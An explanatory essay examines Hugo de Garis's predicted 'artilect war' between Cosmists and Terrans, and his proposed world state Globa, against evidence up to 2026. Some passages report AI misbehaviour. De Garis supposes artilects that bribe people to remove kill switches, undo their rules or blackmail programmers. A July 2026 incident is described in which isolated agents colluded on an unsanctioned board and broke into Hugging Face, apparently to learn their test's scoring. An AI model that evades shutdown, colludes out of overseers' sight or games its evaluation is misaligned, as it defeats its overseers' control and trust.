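# Hugo de Garis's world state "Globa" and the artilect war

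## De Garis and the war he predicted

Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is a retired Australian artificial intelligence researcher. He predicted that late in the twenty-first century humanity would go to war over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people. He called such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect", and the conflict the artilect war. It would be fought between two groups of humans, the Cosmists, who want to build artilects even at the risk of human extinction, and the Terrans, who want nobody ever to build them because they might exterminate humanity. De Garis expected billions of deaths and coined the word gigadeath for that scale. Separately, he argued for a democratic world state, which he named Globa, and called its supporters Globists.

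De Garis published *The Artilect War* in 2005 and *Multis and Monos: Towards the Creation of a Global State* in 2010. A book-length draft of *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) also survives. It sets out the whole prediction and includes a chapter on his own career, so that readers can judge whether to believe him.

### The brain builder

De Garis studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, worked for years in the computer industry, and at forty decided to take a doctorate in AI in Brussels. There he bred neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells) instead of designing them. A typical network had 16 neurons, each connected to every neuron including itself, for 256 connections in all. He wrote the strength of each connection as eight binary digits, so a string of 2,048 bits described the whole network. He started with a population of random strings, had each network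 drive a pair of simulated stick legs, and measured how far the legs walked. He then copied the strings of the best walkers, making a few random changes and swapping some segments between parents, and after hundreds of rounds the legs walked well.

This procedure, called a genetic algorithm, can produce a working circuit that nobody understands. De Garis usually did not try to find out how his circuits worked, and the argument he later wrote for the Terrans depends on that ignorance.

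In 1992 an engineer told de Garis about chips that could be rewired by a string of bits. De Garis realized that by evolving the string he could evolve circuits directly in hardware, at electronic speed. The next year he moved to a laboratory in Kyoto and announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. By 2001 he had the CAM-Brain Machine, which the engineer Michael Korkin built for him in Colorado. It could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in seconds and store 64,000 modules, some 75 million neurons in all. De Garis thought that falling one order of magnitude short of his goal was not bad. He also admitted that the modules sometimes failed to evolve and that he had not yet joined them into an artificial brain.

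He never reached the billion. His next employer, the Brussels laboratory Starlab, went bankrupt in 2001. He taught at Utah State University until 2006 and then moved to China, where in 2008 he was directing the "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University. The four-year project had a budget of 3 million yuan and planned 15,000 modules, under a quarter of what the earlier machine could store. He retired in 2010. This record gives little reason to trust his predicted dates. De Garis held that his own failure would not matter much, since others would succeed. The ethicist Peter Singer, whom he had pressed to write about artilects, replied that he could not tell where de Garis's ideas fell between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

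### The arithmetic of a godlike machine

In *The Artilect War*, a short 2008 conference paper with the same title as the draft, de Garis explains why he expects artilects by estimating the human brain's processing rate. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each connected to roughly 10^4 others, and each connection signals at no more than about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these figures gives 10^16 bit operations a second.

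De Garis estimates the machine's speed by extrapolating Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. If the trend continued, one atom would store one bit by about 2020. A handheld object contains about 10^24 atoms, and an atom can switch state in a femtosecond (10^-15 of a second), so the machine could perform 10^39 operations a second, which the 2008 paper rounds up to 10^40. That is 10^24, or a trillion trillion, times the brain's 10^16. He puts the ratio at 10^36 for an artilect the size of an asteroid.

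De Garis knew that heat was the obvious difficulty. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A machine that erased 10^40 bits a second would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. So the artilect has to use reversible computing, in which circuits destroy no information and in principle need not heat up. The figure of 10^40 therefore depends on both reversible computing and one-bit-per-atom memory. Nobody had built either at anything like that scale, and no one-bit-per-atom memory was on the market by the end of 2020.

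He also concedes that raw capacity is not intelligence. The best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to 10^16 operations a second and were, de Garis wrote, "far from being intelligent by human standards". They lacked knowledge of how the brain uses its circuits, which he expected neuroscience to supply once it had molecular-scale tools. In 2001 he answered the objection that a mind may need something more than computation by arguing that nature assembles intelligent, conscious beings out of molecules, so science can eventually copy the process. That is a fair reason to think human-level machines are possible, but it doesn't show that 10^24 times the switching speed would produce 10^24 times the intelligence, and he gives no rule for the conversion. His political argument doesn't depend on a factor that large, though, because it requires only machines that clearly outclass people.

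### The Cosmist, the Terran and the Cyborgist

De Garis uses the term "species dominance debate" for the quarrel over whether humans should remain the most intelligent species. He expected it to dominate this century's politics, just as the question of who should own capital did in the last century.

The Cosmist first argues that nothing people do matters on the scale of the galaxy, since a human life lasts some eighty years beside one of its 200 billion stars. An artilect could be immortal, leave the Earth, and discover things no human brain can hold. De Garis imagines a visitor with godlike powers who reaches the Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into many-celled creatures. There will be no animals, no Einstein, and no Beethoven. If that is a tragedy, the Cosmist argues, so is refusing to build artilects, even though the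 rise of many-celled life was hard on the bacteria. People cannot say what an artilect's equivalent of the Ninth Symphony would be, any more than a mouse can study general relativity.

De Garis is open about the religious side of Cosmism. It offers awe and purpose to people who cannot believe in miracles, and its believers help to build their own gods. He expects committed Cosmists to value one artilect as highly as a trillion trillion human beings. He also argues that curiosity and striving are in human genes, so people will find it very hard not to build artilects. His other two arguments, economic and military momentum, are forecasts that millions of livelihoods will depend on ever smarter machines and that neither the United States nor China will dare let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. He calls these two arguments "passive", and they give nobody a reason to want artilects.

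Terrans reply that nobody has the right to gamble with the human species. They compare their position to that of a person who kills a burglar to stop him murdering the family, which the law excuses, except that here the family is everyone alive. They also argue that artilects could kill people without hating them, just as humans swat mosquitoes without malice even though a mosquito is a marvel of engineering.

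De Garis expects Terrans to rely most on an argument based on his own laboratory work. A brain has about 10^15 connections, too many for engineers to design, so the builders will have to evolve their machines. Evolved circuits are hard to analyze, so nobody will be able to determine an artilect's attitude to humans from its structure, and therefore nobody will be able to calculate the risk. Testing in the factory wouldn't solve the problem, because a machine near human level might leap far beyond it during the test. Readers of his essays suggested building in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, or fitting a kill switch. De Garis answered that mutation would rewrite any built-in rule and that a clever enough machine could undo it. He added that an artilect might bribe a human to remove the switch, perhaps with a cure for cancer, and that shutting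 down a whole network of artilects could wreck the economy. The argument assumes that evolution is the only way to build such a mind. If engineers could build one whose workings they understood, the Terran case would be much weaker.

Terrans also object that Cosmists would risk the lives of billions of people without their consent. Moving the experiment into deep space would not help, since artilects could come back.

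The Cyborgist (de Garis usually writes "Cyborg") wants to become a godlike artilect by adding components to their own brain, rather than watch such machines from outside. Some of his correspondents thought this could end the whole dispute, because if everyone became an artilect, no separate humanity would remain for the artilects to exterminate. One, who had heard him speak in Melbourne, imagined artilects entering human life gradually until a human body no longer seemed essential to being human. Another proposed moving human memories into the machines, so that the new minds would be built on human thoughts.

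De Garis found this naive because it requires all of humanity to convert at the same rate. He also calculated that a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry would process 10^39 bits a second, compared with the brain's 10^16, so the human share would be about one part in 10^23. Terrans would see such a cyborg as an artilect in human disguise. They would think a mother who gave her baby an implant the size of a grain of sugar had killed the child. Cyborgs would also make matters worse because Terrans could not easily tell them from ordinary people. He granted that the human and machine parts might be comparable with early, modest implants. That stage could last long enough for people to get used to it, given how slowly he expected the technology to mature, but he gives this possibility little attention.

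### Why he saw no compromise

De Garis thought most people feel drawn to both camps, and the audiences he polled split about evenly. But he considered the decision binary. Terrans will accept only zero risk, which requires that nobody build an artilect. Cosmists regard that outcome as a "cosmic tragedy", the killing of gods before their birth. Capping machine intelligence at a level too low for artilects would still be the Terran position, even if it allowed household robots.

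The deadlock turns violent because of timing. De Garis gave the Terrans at least an even chance in a war against Cosmists, who are only human, but no chance against advanced artilects. The Terrans must therefore strike before artilects exist, and they will accept killing a few million Cosmists so that billions of people survive. Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they arm. If no one can predict when a machine will leap ahead, Terrans cannot know how long they can safely wait, which gives them a reason to strike early. De Garis saw a grim irony in humanity coming close to annihilating itself to avoid the risk of annihilation.

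The war also depends on the length of what de Garis called the climbing time, the years between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth. If it is shorter than about five years, he reasoned, the two camps will not have time to form, and any war will be between humans and machines. He guessed that it would last at least ten years, probably much longer, and begin no earlier than 2030.

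### Two roads to war

In de Garis's 2008 paper, the conflict begins with household robots. They improve every year, and as their owners notice the gap between human and machine intelligence closing, they begin to ask how clever the machines will be allowed to get. Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties form. As alarm turns to panic, people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies, burn robot factories and sabotage production. The Terrans, who have been organizing all along, seize a world government and start to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists expect this and have their own weapons and military, so they strike back at once. Billions die, a figure de Garis gets by extrapolating from the death tolls of past wars.

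The 2001 draft describes a longer sequence of events. It begins with a disaster, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or soldier robots running out of control. Governments then ban further progress, universities dismiss Cosmists, and the police watch them at home. At this point de Garis asks what he would do as a Cosmist leader, and answers that he would found a secret society and leave the planet.

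The society would plant a colony, which he names Cosmosia, on an asteroid. A few hundred people would live there, posing as a mining company or as a religious order, which would explain why they never came home. Recruiters would test candidates for loyalty, perhaps by secretly giving them truth drugs. He chose an asteroid because a single leak could bring a nuclear strike on a colony on Earth, while colonists in the asteroid belt would have ample warning of missiles. Some of them would work on artilects while others developed small, easily hidden weapons, such as plagues of molecular machines that destroy human brains or devour plants. Once the Terrans found out and threatened to vaporize the colony, the Cosmists would reveal these weapons, and the two sides would face each other in a new balance of terror. If it broke down, billions on Earth would die. Even if the Terrans won, later generations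 of Cosmists would try again until one succeeded.

The details of the asteroid story matter more than de Garis allowed. He called the story speculation and said its details hardly mattered, since most routes end in gigadeath. But the colony requires affordable space travel and years of perfect secrecy, and it gives the Cosmists a deterrent that might work. The 2008 version requires a world government for the Terrans to capture, and it leaves the two sides living among each other, with no distance to slow a first strike.

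### A Cosmist who raised the alarm

In 2001 de Garis wrote, "So publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist." For about ten years he had presented both cases without choosing. He chose Cosmism after friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to make a choice he would not make himself. He reasoned that a complete Cosmist would have kept working in silence, so his warnings proved that part of him was Terran. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath." He described nightmares in which artilects killed his descendants.

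De Garis kept building. He argued that near-human machines were decades away and that robots would do a great deal of good in the meantime, so it was too early to halt research, but people should already be debating where it led. He also said that he enjoyed publicity and was good at it, and that a campaign for men's liberation in the 1980s had put him in the media more than 150 times and taught him that he could sell a new ideology. Seven years after the draft, he still described himself as highly ambivalent, though the draft shows more clearly that he ultimately wanted humanity, or at least a portion of it, to "go Cosmist" and succeed.

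## Whether such a war is likely

In the 2001 draft, de Garis asked readers to write to him if they could think of a believable future without a catastrophe, because then he might sleep better. He considered eight himself. In one, the Terrans quickly kill a few million Cosmists and everyone else survives. In three others, frightening early experiments deter even the Cosmists, everybody becomes a cyborg, or the artilects ignore people and leave the planet. In the last four, the Cosmists go into deep space, where they die out or build artilects that fly away, kill each other, or fall victim to alien super-artilects. De Garis found some of these plausible, especially those in which the artilects go away. He still judged them improbable, because he thought Terran leaders would never accept the risk of waiting to find out.

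That answer makes the forecast depend more on people than on machines. The Terrans must be willing to kill over a danger nobody can measure, and the Cosmists must be strong enough to fight a long war. De Garis is inconsistent about each side's strength. When he rejects a quick Terran victory, he argues that the two camps will grow in roughly equal numbers and that both will have time to prepare. Elsewhere in the draft, he expects most people to side with the Terrans once they are afraid, and probably every country to adopt Terran policies. Two equal camps could fight a world war, but if every government were Terran, they would be hunting a small sect, and billions would die only if that sect had a superweapon.

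### Time for two sides to form

In the letter that made de Garis think hardest, a reader argued that if electronic brains improve exponentially, the world will learn whether they are hostile before the Cosmists and Terrans have finished arguing. De Garis accepted the logic, so he estimated that a war could happen only if the climb in machine intelligence took at least five years or so. He replied that the climb would be slow because the brain is so hard to understand. He thought it would take at least 50 years even to begin to make real achievements, and he doubted that machines would reach human level within that time. He expected neuroscientists to decipher the brain one piece at a time and engineers to copy each piece into their next machine. Once household products showed real intelligence, he thought, the public and governments would need only five to ten years to react.

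De Garis called this gradual progress an assumption and said he might be wrong. If a few pieces of the puzzle were enough, artilects could escape human control within seconds and the debate would become irrelevant. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thought forecasters habitually predicted progress that was too slow, and in *Reinventing Humanity* (2006) he called the neglect of exponential growth the most important failure in predictions of the future. De Garis took exponential growth into account. He printed a table of doublings in which the first seven take 0.1 only to 12.8 and the next fifteen take it past 400,000, and he thought AI was still among the early doublings.

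Engineers then took a route he had not expected. They built large language models, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, without first understanding the brain and without nanotechnology or one-bit-per-atom memory. By late 2026 such systems were proving open mathematical conjectures and finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. An older forecast of his has held up better. De Garis (1989), in *What If AI Succeeds?*, expected researchers to learn to use massive computing power in brainlike ways within two human generations, or by roughly the 2040s.

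The early start weakens his answer to the letter, because that answer assumed the brain would be slow to decipher. If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 counts as the first sign of real machine intelligence, the rise began more than seven years before his earliest date of 2030, and his five-year minimum ends in November 2027. By his own rule, explosive growth before then would leave no time for an artilect war. Steep but steady progress would still give the camps the years he thought they needed. His claim about unpredictability has held up better than his timetable, since trained networks are also very hard to interpret.

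### Merging with the machines, or trusting them

Kurzweil was optimistic mainly because he expected people and machines to merge. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) quotes Kurzweil's 2005 claim that AI will reflect human values "because it will be us". On this view there will be no separate species to fight over. De Garis replied that people would merge at different rates, that rich countries could afford the change sooner than poor ones, and that millions of people would find the idea repellent however well it worked. He admitted that this objection was harder to judge than the others, since people who saw their friends benefit might follow them.

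So far machines have advanced much faster than the merging of humans with them. Implants that let people control a computer have gone mainly to patients in medical trials, while anyone with a phone can use a capable AI system. This weakens Kurzweil's argument, because very capable machines may arrive while nearly everyone is still unmodified. The slow spread of implants also removes one of de Garis's causes of war for now, since Terrans have no disguised cyborgs to fear.

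De Garis's *The Coming Artilect War* (2012) reports a separate objection from Kurzweil, that any war between the Terrans and the other groups would be quick and one-sided because the artilects' side would be so much more intelligent. De Garis answered that the Terrans would therefore have to strike while the two sides were still comparable. Striking early would avoid certain defeat but make the war harder to start, because Terran leaders would have to persuade millions of people to kill their neighbours over machines that were not yet overwhelming and that many of those people used every day.

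Other critics doubted that the machines would be dangerous enough to fight over. In *Debate on AGI* (2009), a film posted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, J. Storrs Hall, president of the Foresight Institute, defended the view that rising machine intelligence would create a utopia. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had edited a journal issue on artificial brains with de Garis, was more cautious. In his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he disputed the claim by the Singularity Institute, a research group in California, that advanced AI built without a proof of its friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. Goertzel replied that nobody had shown this, and that researchers would learn to make such systems safe by building early ones and studying them.

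According to *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), de Garis argued that Terran politicians would reject anything the Singularity Institute's experts told them, whatever its technical merits, because the stakes were too high. This is a shrewd point, since even unjustified fear of artilects could start a war. But people who distrust experts about a dangerous technology usually have ways to stop it other than war. Germans who distrusted assurances about nuclear power fought it for decades with protests, lawsuits and votes, and their country closed its last reactors in 2023. De Garis gives no reason why a Terran majority, which could legislate, would choose extermination instead.

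### Geraci's religious reading

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, explains such forecasts by what they offer believers. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI, where they carry the authority of science. His main examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and de Garis is a secondary one. In a later essay, Geraci and Robinson argue that engineers who promise a transcendent future of cyborgs and uploaded minds are doing religious work.

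De Garis would have accepted part of this, since he himself called Cosmism a scientist's religion. The Cyborgist, who sheds human limits and becomes a god, matches the pattern closely. The Cosmist matches it less well, because an apocalypse normally ends with the faithful saved, whereas de Garis's Cosmists may build their gods and then be killed by them along with everyone else.

A prediction that follows a religious pattern can still be true, but the pattern is a reason for suspicion when the author treats the ending as fixed and the steps as interchangeable. De Garis did both in the draft, writing that there was "a kind of cosmic inevitability" about the rise of the artilect and that the details of how the war broke out did not matter much. But if Geraci is right that machine gods meet a religious need, de Garis is more likely to be right that some people will become devoted to building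 them. Most devout movements never start a war, though, and those that do generally need a state or an army.

### The graph behind gigadeath

In 2008 de Garis printed the graph from which he derived billions of deaths. It shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, followed by a rising line to "Billions" for the artilect war. He gives no formula. The simplest reading is exponential growth from 1815 to 1945, continued for another 145 years to 2090:

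deaths in 2090 = deaths in 1945 × (deaths in 1945 ÷ deaths in 1815)^(145/130)

If the Second World War killed 50 million people, the ratio is 50. Raising it to the power 145/130 gives about 78, and 78 times 50 million is 3.9 billion deaths. If the war killed 100 million, the same steps give 17 billion, far more than the number of people now alive.

The result depends greatly on the choice of points. One million deaths is low for the Napoleonic Wars, since historians usually give several million when they include civilians. Starting from 5 million cuts the forecast by a factor of six. De Garis's own numbers also make it possible to start from the First World War instead, which gives anything from 7 billion to an absurd 567 billion.

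| Starting point | Deaths in the Second World War | Projected deaths in 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million (de Garis) | 50 million | 3.9 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 1 million (de Garis) | 100 million | 17 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million | 50 million | 0.65 billion |
| Napoleonic Wars, 5 million | 100 million | 2.8 billion |
| First World War, 20 million (de Garis) | 50 million | 6.9 billion |
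| First World War, 20 million (de Garis) | 100 million | 567 billion |

He also left out wars that do not fit his curve. The Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war of 1850 to 1864, killed some 20 million people by common estimates, as many as he gives for the First World War half a century later. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although his curve implies that a major war today would cause more than half a billion deaths.

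Statisticians who study deaths across hundreds of wars find no such curve. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined two thousand years of wars and found that death tolls have a "fat tail", meaning that a few enormous wars account for much of the killing and the average of past wars badly understates how deadly a future one could be. They found no trend in the time between very large wars. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller likewise concluded in *Only the Dead* (2019) that wars had become no less prone to escalate over the past two centuries.

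Their work undermines de Garis's method but doesn't rule out a huge war. In a fat-tailed record, three points can rise steeply by chance, so they can't establish a rate of growth. Nor can the decades since 1945 establish that huge wars are over. A war could kill billions because the weapons already exist. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly by famine. De Garis could have cited the arsenals instead of his graph, but he would still have needed to show that a dispute over artilects could lead to their use.

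### Shows of hands and opinion polls

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked audiences to vote yes or no on whether they personally felt that humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe out humanity. He had first expected about 10 percent Cosmists and 90 percent Terrans, but the votes fell between 40/60 and 60/40. He took this roughly even split as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be.

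The people who answered had chosen to attend a lecture on artilects and had just heard an enthusiastic builder describe them. They were probably more interested in AI than the general public, and those who voted by raising a hand could see how everyone else was voting. The question's wording encourages both answers, since "godlike" favours the project and the mention of extinction counts against it. It has no option for people who would build such machines later, or only with proof of safety. The votes show that the Cosmist case can persuade a good part of a willing audience even when the question states the risk, but they can't show how a whole population would divide.

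For *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*, the Future of Life Institute (2025) polled a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the existing course of fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has a stake in the answer, and its percentages aren't directly comparable with de Garis's because it asked different questions. Still, the result is closer to his gut feeling about a Terran majority than to his even split.

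Many of the people in that 64 percent would accept superhuman machines on conditions, a position de Garis thought people would abandon under pressure. Neither question measures whether anyone would fight. De Garis noticed that most of his listeners were torn, as he was. If a room divides evenly because the people in it are undecided, few of them are likely to go to war over the question.

### Factions, violence and incidents up to December 2026

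De Garis expected household robots to make the public worry, and in *The Coming Artilect War* he forecast that nearly everyone would own one within about a decade. According to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), he also believed that two forthcoming films would make species dominance a mainstream issue by 2014. The issue became mainstream only in the 2020s, and more because of chatbots than robots.

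People who resemble his Terrans have since organized. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* whose signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories' position is not Terran by de Garis's definition, since a Terran wants artilects never to exist. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has come closer to the logic of a first strike. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he wrote that governments enforcing a worldwide halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

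Yudkowsky's target is a data centre, which may be the biggest departure from de Garis's war. In the 2001 draft, de Garis worried that nanotechnology would let one person build an artilect in a basement. A ban would then require spying on private homes, and stopping the work for good would mean killing the people who knew how to do it. Training today's most capable models takes huge data centres and scarce chips, which governments can find and disable without killing millions of people. If training becomes cheap enough for one person to do in a basement, a ban will face the same problems.

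Cosmists exist too. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that machines will inevitably succeed humans and that people should plan for this rather than resist it. But few AI developers speak this way. Their companies sell AI as a tool that will benefit people, and most of the speed of development comes from economic and military rivalry, which de Garis discussed as "momentum". If that rivalry led the United States and China to war, both sides would be building AI and neither would be Terran. De Garis is still torn. In the interview summarized in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, he treats current AI systems almost as intellectual companions but doubts that humanity can guarantee control over machines that keep improving themselves.

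De Garis predicted that a fanatical fringe would turn to sabotage and the assassination of company heads long before any war, and there have been early signs of violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI said it remained committed to non-violence. In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote afterwards that nobody had been hurt. These incidents fit the sequence de Garis predicted, but they would also fit a future in which the fanatics remain a small minority, as they have in many bitter disputes.

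The draft's turning point is an "incident" that leads governments to ban further progress. De Garis doubted that it would happen first in homes, because he thought companies would test household machines thoroughly. His examples of possible incidents included weapons networks that became too autonomous and a network of artilects that blackmailed its programmers for better hardware.

The closest event to such a war so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how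 the test was scored.

The break-in matches de Garis's expectation that trouble would start in a developer's tests, with machines acting together in ways their makers had not allowed, though the motive was much pettier than blackmail. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. De Garis had allowed for a response like this, far short of a ban, because he expected people to get used to a constant threat and politicians to protect an economy that depended on smart machines. He thought it might take a longer series of worse incidents before the public forced politicians to act.

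## What Globa is and how it was meant to arise

De Garis also made a hopeful forecast for the decades in which he expected the artilect dispute to intensify. The glossary of his 2001 draft defines Globa as a planetary state with its own court and armed force. He calls the idea "techno-optimism", in contrast to the "techno-pessimism" of the artilect war, but he then thought a global state unlikely within the next few decades. In *Globa: Accelerating Technologies Will Create a Global State by 2050*, an essay for the KurzweilAI website that summarizes *Multis and Monos*, de Garis (2011) argued that faster communications would give humanity one language, one culture and democratic governments everywhere. He expected a single government to follow by about the middle of the century, though he doubted that it could withstand the dispute over artilects.

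### The state he had in mind

Globa would have a constitution, a president, a parliament with global political parties, a civil service, a court, police and a military. It would collect taxes, issue a currency called the Globo, provide health insurance, and set policies on incomes, raw materials and migration. De Garis wanted it to scrap nuclear weapons, ban the arms trade, end poverty and deal with environmental problems. It would also value happiness above wealth and spread what he called "globist propaganda".

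These powers go far beyond keeping the peace. A government with an incomes policy for the whole planet would have to decide how much a Norwegian should give up for a Malawian. De Garis lists the institutions but doesn't explain how parliament would share out its seats, who would elect the president, or whether a region could leave. If seats followed population, India and China would hold about a third of them, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes both countries as autocracies. De Garis could answer that Globa comes only after every country has become a democracy, but then his plan depends on the chain of events that is supposed to make them democratic.

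### Faster connections and everybody's media

De Garis's account of how Globa would arise begins with a trend he named BRAD, for "Bit Rate Annual Doubling", in which internet speed doubles every year. Thirty doublings would multiply the speed by about a billion, and forty by about a trillion. He expected the trillionfold increase by 2051. People would then see life-size three-dimensional images as vivid as a meeting in the same room, and everyone on Earth could receive the media of every country.

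Doubling every year from 2011 to 2026 would have made connections 32,768 times faster. The network company Akamai measured a worldwide average of about 2 megabits a second in early 2011. Speedtest, which people use to test their own connections, reported a median of about 100 megabits a second for fixed lines in 2025. One figure is an average and the other a median, from different samples, but those differences can't explain the gap between a 50-fold gain and a 32,768-fold one. Speeds have doubled roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate the trillionfold gain would take about a century.

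The shortfall need not undermine his argument, because a high-definition film needs only about 5 megabits a second. Most people with a good connection could already watch the world's television if they were allowed to. Copyright licences, data prices and censorship get in the way, and faster lines remove none of them. Nord and colleagues found that government censorship of the media had worsened in 44 countries over ten years. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

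### English and the Chinese script

De Garis imagined a small child in the 2020s who notices that about 60 percent of available programmes are in English and decides to master it. A telecommunications minister in a small country sees the same figure and starts broadcasting in English as well as the national language. A few years later the share is 70 percent, so more children and ministers do the same, until every country broadcasts in English. The basic mechanism is sound, because a language becomes more useful as more people use it.

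English has spread widely as a second language, but its share of the internet has not grown. W3Techs, a firm that surveys websites, found English on about half of them in 2025, less than the 60 percent de Garis started from. Many of the people who came online after 2011 wanted material in their own languages. Machine translation now further weakens the incentive to learn English, because the child can watch a foreign programme with subtitles or dubbing and the minister can leave the translating to the viewers' software. Ideas may cross borders more easily this way than through a single language, but they would do so without the pressure toward one culture that de Garis needed English to create.

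De Garis ruled out Chinese because of its "incredibly clumsy and stupid writing system" and wrote that China was, as far as he knew, the only country without an alphabet. This is a strange mistake, since he had spent eight years in Japan, where people write with Chinese characters and two sets of syllable signs. Learning thousands of characters takes years, which is a fair reason to doubt that Chinese will become the world's language. But nearly all Chinese adults can read them, and most people type them on a phone by spelling the sound in Latin letters.

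### Satellites against dictators

Satellites would then beam down lessons at every level from kindergarten to doctoral seminars. Poor people would buy a cheap video player, on the black market if necessary, and use the lessons to educate themselves and join the middle class. They would then demand a say in government, which would end the last dictatorships. De Garis called this "dedictation" and expected it within 40 years, because the world was gaining two democracies a year.

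KurzweilAI published the essay on 19 January 2011, five days after protesters who had organized partly through Facebook drove Tunisia's president from the country. For a while, events seemed to match de Garis's predictions. Tunisia became a democracy, but a later president suspended its parliament in 2021. Nord and colleagues now list it among the countries lowering their region's average level of democracy.

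De Garis's figure of two new democracies a year was fair for the past, if slightly high. By Nord and colleagues' count, the world had 36 democracies in 1975 and 91 in 2009, a gain of 1.6 a year. At de Garis's rate, the remaining 88 or so countries would have needed 44 years, so his estimate of forty was reasonable arithmetic. At that rate there would have been 123 democracies by 2025, but the number peaked at 95 in 2016 and fell to 87 by 2025. Because some countries are hard to classify, the 2025 figure could be anywhere from 74 to 95, but even the top of that range is no higher than the peak. The share of people living in democracies fell from half in 2005 to 26 percent in 2025. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026), which uses a separate measure, reports that global freedom declined in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row.

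The trend could turn again. Nord and colleagues found that 70 percent of autocracies that begin to democratize succeed. But few begin. In 2025, 18 countries were democratizing, while 44 were becoming more autocratic.

De Garis was right about much of the equipment. Companies now sell satellite internet access, and Iranians have smuggled in terminals for one service, Starlink, to get around censorship. Iran made using them a crime in 2025. His assumption that educated, better-off people bring dictatorships down was weaker. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that higher incomes help existing democracies survive but do little to create new ones. China has become much richer since 2011, and Nord and colleagues still place it in their most autocratic category.

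### Peace between democracies

De Garis states as fact that democracies do not go to war against each other, because their voters do not allow it. Political scientists call this the democratic peace, and Immanuel Kant argued for an early version of it in 1795. The statistical pattern is unusually strong. In 2021 Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that, for a hidden cause to account for the pattern, it would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of countries.

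Scholars mostly dispute why democracies rarely fight each other and how far the pattern reaches. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in 1995 that pairs of democracies were no more peaceful than other pairs before 1914, and that after 1945 a shared enemy, the Soviet Union, could account for much of the difference. If so, a world of only democracies would lack the shared enemy that had kept them together. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries with weak institutions are especially prone to war while they are becoming democratic. De Garis's route would take nearly ninety countries through that stage in forty years.

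His own explanation doesn't fit the evidence well either. Voters have supported many wars against dictatorships, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, so a general reluctance to fight can't explain why democracies don't fight one another. Elections alone don't prevent war either. India and Pakistan both hold them, but in May 2025 they fought with combat aircraft, drones and missiles. Nord and colleagues class both as electoral autocracies, which hold elections but don't meet the other conditions of a democracy, so by their measure the clash wasn't between democracies. It still suggests that "dedictation" would have to produce well-functioning democracies before it produced peace.

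De Garis expected peace to free more than a trillion dollars a year from arms spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put world military spending at a record $2,887 billion in 2025, the eleventh annual rise in a row. Spending in Central and Western Europe grew by 81 percent between 2016 and 2025. Those countries are mostly democracies, and they are arming against Russia, not each other, as the democratic peace would predict. But this leaves very little money for humanitarian work while large autocracies remain.

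De Garis also counts the end of war twice, as a result of universal democracy and as a reason for creating Globa. If universal democracy ends war, it does so before Globa exists, and the arms budgets are already free to spend. The case for Globa would then depend on what it did about poverty, the environment and the leftover nuclear weapons.

### One culture and one bloc

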